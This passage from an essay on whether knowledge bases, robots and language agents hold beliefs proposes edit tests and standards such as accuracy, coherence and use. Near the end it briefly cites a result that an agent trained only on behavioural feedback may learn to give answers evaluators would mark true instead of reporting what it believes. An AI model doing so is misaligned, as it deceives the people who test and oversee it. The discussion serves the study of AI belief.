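The experiments used three language models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without retraining them, and varied only the information the component gave them. Some agents had to rely on their own record of the game, while others could also query the component for probabilities about what they hadn't observed. Access to these probabilities improved performance, adding to the benefit simulation already provided. So the agents used the component's statements to decide what to do, at least often enough to affect the results.

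Still, some of the improvement may have come from better record-keeping. An agent could work out from its own history which drawers it hasn't opened, if it kept careful track. The component does this perfectly, and also answers questions about where the agent is and what it is carrying. The games are also unusually easy to describe, because the researchers knew in advance every place a mug could be, and nobody could write such a list for a real house, let alone for common sense.

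An agent won't necessarily use a statement that is available to it. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Qian and others in which language-model agents had access to a perfect simulator of their environment. The agents often failed to consult it when it would have helped, or misused its output, and some did worse when they had to use it. The same could easily happen with a curated graph, however accurate.

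It is also unclear which part of this system would hold the beliefs. The component calculates probabilities in response to evidence, but only the language model acts. Only the two together do most of what a belief is supposed to do.

### What engineers mean by "belief"

Both of these systems have "belief" in their names as a technical term. When an agent can't observe the whole state of the world, engineers use "belief state" for the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done. For the mug, the belief state is the list of places with their probabilities, which add up to 1.

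BeliefMem's numbers don't fit even this definition. In the example above, the two conclusions about API X had 0.65 and 0.58, which add up to 1.23, although the service can't be both permanently down and only temporarily limited. Liao and colleagues explain that each number measures the evidence for one conclusion separately, and that a full set of probabilities would be impractical when new possibilities keep turning up. That is a reasonable engineering decision, but it means that "belief" refers to two different mathematical objects, neither of which was designed to settle what a belief is.

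Cyc had a similar problem with the word "causal". Copeland pointed out that its staff just attached this label to certain "if ... then" statements. In standard logic, such a statement is true whenever its "then" part is true. Everyone dies eventually, so "If you eat eggs Benedict again, you will die" is true, and so is "If you don't eat eggs Benedict again, you will die." Similarly, if Freddie's fork squashed a chip, the statement "If Dan's foot came down on the chip, the chip was squashed" is true. A foot is the kind of thing that squashes chips, so nothing in Cyc's account prevents somebody from labelling this statement "causal". Cyc might then infer from the squashed chip that Dan's foot came down on it. Labelling an entry "belief" doesn't make anything believe it, just as the "causal" label didn't give Cyc an understanding of causes.

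A label can affect a language model's behaviour, though, because the model may read it. A model that reads "belief, 0.65: API X is down" may be more willing to try API X than one that reads "fact: API X is down". Researchers could measure the difference by changing only the label. If the model then behaved differently, its behaviour, rather than the designers' choice of label, would be evidence of how it uses the entry.

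## How to judge a particular component

Since labels don't settle whether a system believes an entry, an assessor has to look at how the component works, and can do much of this without first choosing a theory of belief or meaning. Five questions help, and it is best to ask them in this order:

1. **Which system is the candidate believer?** It might be the store, the store with its engine, an assistant that consults them, or the organisation that runs them all.
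2. **How does that system mark a statement as true, and not merely recorded?** The mark might be a rank, a truth value within a microtheory, or a place in a robot's current model of the world.
3. **What leads the system or its editors to add, revise or remove an entry?** It might be a form, a camera, another entry or a vote among editors.
4. **What changes elsewhere when somebody edits one entry?** The edit might affect answers, plans, other entries or nothing at all.
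5. **What fixes the entry's reference?** It might be the intentions of the person who typed it, the thing that caused it, or the task it serves.

### The believer and the mark

The assessor should write down the system's boundaries before testing it. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a failure by moving them. If the shelter's store lists Fido as a dog but its assistant treats him as a wolf, somebody could decide afterwards that the store alone was the believer.

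Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations mainly in the language model, and for dispositions to act mainly in the chatbot that runs on it. They point out that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of representations and dispositions. With a knowledge base, the two can be in even more separate systems, since one organisation may maintain the statement while another organisation's software acts. The assessor therefore has to find both the representation and the disposition, and show that the action depends on the statement.

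The mark matters only if some program treats marked and unmarked statements differently. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) says that an agent should use a belief as an unconditional premise and act on it, but should draw the consequences of a working hypothesis only conditionally, to decide what to check next. For example, if the assistant believes that Fido is a cat, it orders cat food, but if it only suspects this, it might arrange a DNA test and work out what he would eat if the test confirmed it.

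Agolli is mainly interested in agents that keep a conclusion while judging it unjustified. For example, the assistant might renew Fido's dog licence but say, when asked, that the entry isn't good enough evidence that he is a dog. This could simply mean that two prompts produced two unrelated outputs. Agolli's test is to vary the grounds of each state separately, which the assessor could do here in two steps:

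- Change the entry about Fido, but leave the shelter's record of how often its forms are wrong. The renewal should change and the stated judgement should not.
- Restore the entry, and change the record of errors instead. Now the judgement should change and the renewal should not.

If both predictions hold, there are probably two attitudes with separate grounds, rather than one that the assistant expresses inconsistently. The two attitudes might still belong to separate components instead of one agent.

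### Information and use

The questions about what causes an entry and what changes after an edit match a division Chalmers finds in most theories of mental content. Information principles base a state's content on what causes it, so a state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. Use principles base content on the state's effects, so a state represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats.

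Researchers have applied both kinds of test to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. They found a pattern of internal activity that appeared especially when the model received text or pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, which is evidence from information. When they amplified the pattern, the model kept bringing up the bridge, which is evidence from use.

Chalmers expects that neither information nor use will determine content on its own. Principles based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Principles based on use handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. He notes that theorists increasingly appeal to both, and that some rely mainly on information for perception and mainly on use for thought.

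The shelter's entries show why this helps. The feeding program's use of them shows that Dog doesn't mean keystrokes, but leaves open whether it means "dog" or "dog or wolf". If owners normally write "dog" on the form only for dogs, the causes of the entries favour "dog". Ownership has no distinctive appearance for a camera to detect, so interpreting an entry such as owns(Ann, Fido) depends more on how it is used to send bills and return lost animals.

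Someone who thinks the store's content is borrowed can accept all of this evidence, because the typed entries still come from people who know what dogs are.

Chalmers also points out that on the most popular theories, content depends on a system's surroundings as well as what is inside it. Two shelters could have identical files about different dogs called Fido. To identify the dog, an assessor would have to find out which animal the staff had in mind, or which one the entry affects. Chalmers thinks a description that people associate with the word (here, perhaps "the animal in kennel 4") is usually enough to explain behaviour.

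It helps to describe a case in which the entry would be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses Harding's proposal that anything that represents a property must be able to misrepresent it. Someone who can't say what would make Dog(Fido) false hasn't yet explained what it is about.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a language model is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. A language model's internal states are hard to read, so researchers first have to find a pattern of activity that might mark sentences as true. In a store with an engine, the candidate mark is usually easy to see, and the assessor can apply each standard to it.

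**Accuracy.** A model's beliefs should be mostly true on questions where it ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain its success. But high accuracy can also come from tracking another property that coincides with truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences with "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had evidently picked up something other than truth.

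High accuracy in a hand-built store mostly reflects its curators' care, and a printed encyclopedia can be accurate too. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that for a model trained on specially curated data, it may be better to ask whether its beliefs are reasonable given what it has received. That question also suits a hand-built store. If Fido's owner lied on the form, Dog(Fido) is false, but it is still the entry to expect from a system that relies on forms. The assessor should also look for false statements with good sources and true statements with poor ones, since a high rank might only mean that a statement has good sources.

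**Coherence.** The marked statements should be consistent, and rephrasing a statement shouldn't change whether the engine accepts it. If the store has a separate predicate for being chased, an engine that accepts chases(Fido, Tibbles) should also accept that Tibbles is chased by Fido. The engine should accept combinations of statements too. If it accepts that Fido chases Tibbles and that Tibbles is a cat, it should accept the conjunction of the two. The original Fido system handles "not" poorly, since it can't conclude that Fido is not a cat. Coherence isn't enough on its own, because a coherent set of sentences may merely describe an imaginary world. A microtheory about a cartoon might be more coherent than one about a real shelter.

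**Uniformity** requires a mark to mean the same thing whatever the subject. Suppose Wikidata's editors used the preferred rank for the latest population of a city but for the best-supported date of a painting. A program that read "preferred" as "true" would miss this difference. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because it lets researchers find beliefs in new areas. A system that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects might still have beliefs in some sense. This matters for Cyc, whose specialised modules keep statements in different formats.

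**Use.** The system should use the mark to decide what to do. In Herrmann and Levinstein's imagined example, somebody who wants to stay dry in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as closer to false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. This is hard to test across many tasks because nobody fully understands how a language model combines such states. In a hand-built knowledge base, anyone with editing rights can change a sentence and see how the system then behaves.

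Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. It seems reasonable to require that a store at least keep accepted statements until the system has a reason to drop them.

### An edit test for Fido

Suppose the assistant, the engine and the store together are the candidate believer. The store contains the five original assertions and three more: no dog is a cat, every dog needs a licence, and Fido lives in kennel 4. The shelter has twelve dogs. The assessor makes a copy of the whole system, so that nobody feeds the real Fido the wrong food, and replaces Dog(Fido) with Cat(Fido). Before looking at any results, the assessor writes down these predictions:

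| What to check | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Is Fido a dog? | Yes | No |
| Is Fido a mammal? | Yes, because he is a dog | Yes, because he is a cat |
| Does any cat chase a cat? | Unknown | Yes, Fido chases Tibbles |
| What kind of animal is in kennel 4? | A dog | A cat |
| What food does the assistant order for Fido? | Dog food | Cat food |
| How many dogs does it budget for? | Twelve | Eleven |
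| Does it renew Fido's dog licence? | Yes | No |
| Does Fido chase Tibbles? | Yes | Yes |
| Is Tibbles a cat? | Yes | Yes |

The mammal question is useful because the answer stays the same and only the justification changes. An assessor who recorded just "yes" or "no" would miss that change. The last two rows are included to check that the edit hasn't disturbed unrelated statements.

The list follows RippleEdits, a test from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) that checks what else changes when researchers edit one fact in a language model. It covers facts up to two steps away from the edited one. In an example from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then give the new sibling's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. It should also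 name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded the label. The question about kennel 4 is the same kind of test, applied to Fido.

RippleEdits also checks whether an edit preserves other correct values. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) lists this criterion as "forgetfulness". If Fido has two owners and an edit replaces one, the other should remain.

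### What a partial change would show

If only the direct answer changes, the system may be repeating the entry without using it as a premise. Language models often behave similarly after researchers edit their weights. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known people and things. One editing method, AlphaEdit, scored 1.000 when a question used another name for the edited subject, but 0.210 on logical consequences. It scored 0.000 on questions that reached the subject through another fact, like the one about Paisley Park.

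An inference engine should do much better on logical consequences, because its designers built it to draw them. For the same reason, its success there is only modest evidence of belief. The food budget would be more informative if nobody had written a rule connecting it to individual entries.

If the answers change but the assistant still orders dog food, something other than the entry controls the orders, as with the delivery robot that reports that the bridge is open but takes the tunnel. If the orders change but the answers don't, the entry is more like one of Stich's states that carry information without being beliefs. If only the licence renewal stays the same, the likely explanation is that nobody deleted an old conclusion. That would be a fault in how the system revises its beliefs, which people also have.

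Some results will fit neither verdict. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Chalmers describes an edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there, but didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. He suggests treating unstable cases in AI like the cases in people that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. An assessor can report which uses changed instead of answering yes or no.

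### Controls

The most important control is to put the same words somewhere the system shouldn't treat them as true. The assessor restores Dog(Fido) and writes "Fido is a cat" in a visitor's joke on the shelter's website, which the assistant also reads. In Cyc, the assessor could put the statement in a microtheory about a cartoon, or in a report of what George Washington believes. In Wikidata, the assessor could give it the deprecated rank. The food orders shouldn't change. If they change as much as they did after the real edit, the system is responding to the words wherever they appear, and marking a statement as accepted makes no difference.

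Several other controls are easy to add:

- **Ask everything before the edit, several times.** Language models vary from one run to the next. In Slocum and colleagues' study, the unedited model's answers already fitted many of the false claims about recent events, because the claims were plausible.
- **Make an irrelevant edit.** Changing the colour of Fido's collar shouldn't affect his food.
- **Reverse the edit.** If restoring Dog(Fido) doesn't restore the old behaviour, something else may have changed, or the system may have stored conclusions that it can't withdraw.
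- **Separate the entry from other evidence.** An assistant with a camera may reject Cat(Fido) because it has a clear picture of a dog. That would be evidence that it checks entries, so the assessor should repeat the test with an animal it hasn't seen.

The test also shouldn't consist only of questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. The agent might learn to give answers that its evaluators would count as true, instead of reporting what it believes. The theorem is about training, but a test made up of questions has a similar weakness, because a system could answer "cat" only because an assessor would mark that answer correct. Ordinary tasks that nobody presents as part of the test, such as ordering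 next month's food, make this explanation less likely.

### Four cases

**An unqueried copy of Wikidata.** No system queries this copy, so the only candidate believer is the file itself. Its statements have ranks, but no program uses them to filter. Nobody updates the file, and if somebody changed Elvis Presley's date of birth, nothing else would change. The identifiers still refer to what Wikidata's editors used them to identify. The statements would have effects if somebody connected a query program, but the file lacks one now, whereas a sleeping person already has everything needed to use their beliefs.

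When Cyc answers questions, the best candidate for holding beliefs is the knowledge base together with its inference engine. A statement's truth value within a microtheory marks whether it is treated as true there, and Cycorp's staff and the truth maintenance system revise what is stored. Editing a statement should change Cyc's answers and justifications, but Cyc has few plans of its own that an edit could change.

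The request about appendectomies would make a good edit test. If the rule about removed parts makes Cyc read "and" as "or", deleting the rule should stop this, and Cyc might then search for patients who had the operation in both years. If Cyc still read "and" as "or", something else would be responsible, such as another rule or special code. Cycorp could run this test much more easily than outsiders.

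If Shakey, a robot that plans from a stored model, has beliefs, the believer would be the whole robot, including its computer. The formula INROOM(BOX1, R1) resembles a belief when it is in the current model, a desire when it is a goal, and a supposition when it is in a future state that the planning program is considering. The program treats these three cases differently.

If the assessor changes the box's stored location from R2 to R3, Shakey should plan a route to R3. The assessor can then see whether the robot's sensors lead the system to correct the entry. This single trial tests both whether the system uses the entry and whether it responds to evidence. However, the formulas can contribute only to conclusions about rooms, doors, boxes and the robot's own position.

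When a language agent reads a curated graph, the candidate for holding beliefs might be the model during a single lookup, or the model, software and graph together over several weeks. The edit test for Fido applies directly, and its result is easier to interpret because the model presumably learned nothing about Fido in training. The assessor could also test entries that contradict what the model learned.

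Slocum and colleagues found that models used facts from a prompt in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven, but often gave those facts up when challenged. If models treated retrieved entries the same way, that would be a reason to attribute the belief to the larger system rather than to the model.

The table below shows what each of the six views implies about these cases. Three of the views are mainly about meaning, so their rows cover only what the stored statements mean, not whether they are beliefs.

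| View | Unqueried copy of Wikidata | Cyc answering questions | Robot planning from a stored model | Language agent reading a curated graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system believes what it is useful to say it believes | No beliefs | Beliefs, though perhaps only about its records | Beliefs about rooms and boxes | Beliefs, if they help to predict what it does |
| A belief is a stored sentence used in the right way | No beliefs | A partial case, because it combines and revises statements but hardly acts | Beliefs on a narrow subject | Beliefs, if edits change its reasoning and plans |
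| Meaning is a place in a web of inference | Very little, since nothing draws inferences from it | A great deal, but without a settled reference | Only what planning requires | Whatever the model infers from the entries |
| Meaning needs contact with the world | None for Harnad; for Millikan, the copy keeps the functions of the original | Indirect contact, through staff and users | Direct contact with what it senses and moves | Depends on its sensors and actions |
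| Meaning is borrowed from people | The editors' meaning | The meaning Cycorp's staff intended | The engineers' meaning | The editors' meaning |
| The believer is the larger system | No believer | The system that relies on Cyc, if there is one | The whole robot | The agent, if it regularly consults and trusts the graph |

### What tests can settle

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) quotes the claim that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". Many of the disagreements in the table are largely empirical too. Tests can show whether Cyc's general rules affect answers in new cases, whether an agent treats deprecated statements differently, and whether it consults the graph or relies on its training. They could also show that a stored sentence has no effect on a robot's driving, which would count against saying that the robot believes it.

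Other disagreements would remain even with a complete record of the system's behaviour. Rupert could accept that an agent's plans depend on the graph and still say that the graph is only a reference work. Someone who thinks belief requires conscious experience could accept every result of the edit test and still deny that the system believes anything. A disk that acquired its contents by accident would pass and fail the same tests as an ordinary copy, so the tests can't show whether Millikan is right that history matters. Editing Dog(Fido) also can't rule out a reading on which "Fido" stands for the cat, if that reading reinterprets the predicates to match.

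How much action belief requires depends at least partly on what we mean by "belief". Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, quote the computer scientist Don Perlis, who describes a belief, from a programmer's point of view, as a piece of data that is true or false and that an agent can reason with. Cyc has millions of beliefs by this standard, provided that it counts as an agent. Ma and Valton themselves emphasise a disposition both to reason and to act as if the statement were true, and Cyc meets only part of that standard.

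They suspect that little would be lost by speaking of "belief-like states" instead. A shelter manager who wants to know whether a wrong entry will lead to a wrong licence application would lose nothing. The choice of word matters more to somebody who thinks that only genuine believers can know things, and that knowledge is part of what makes a life go well.
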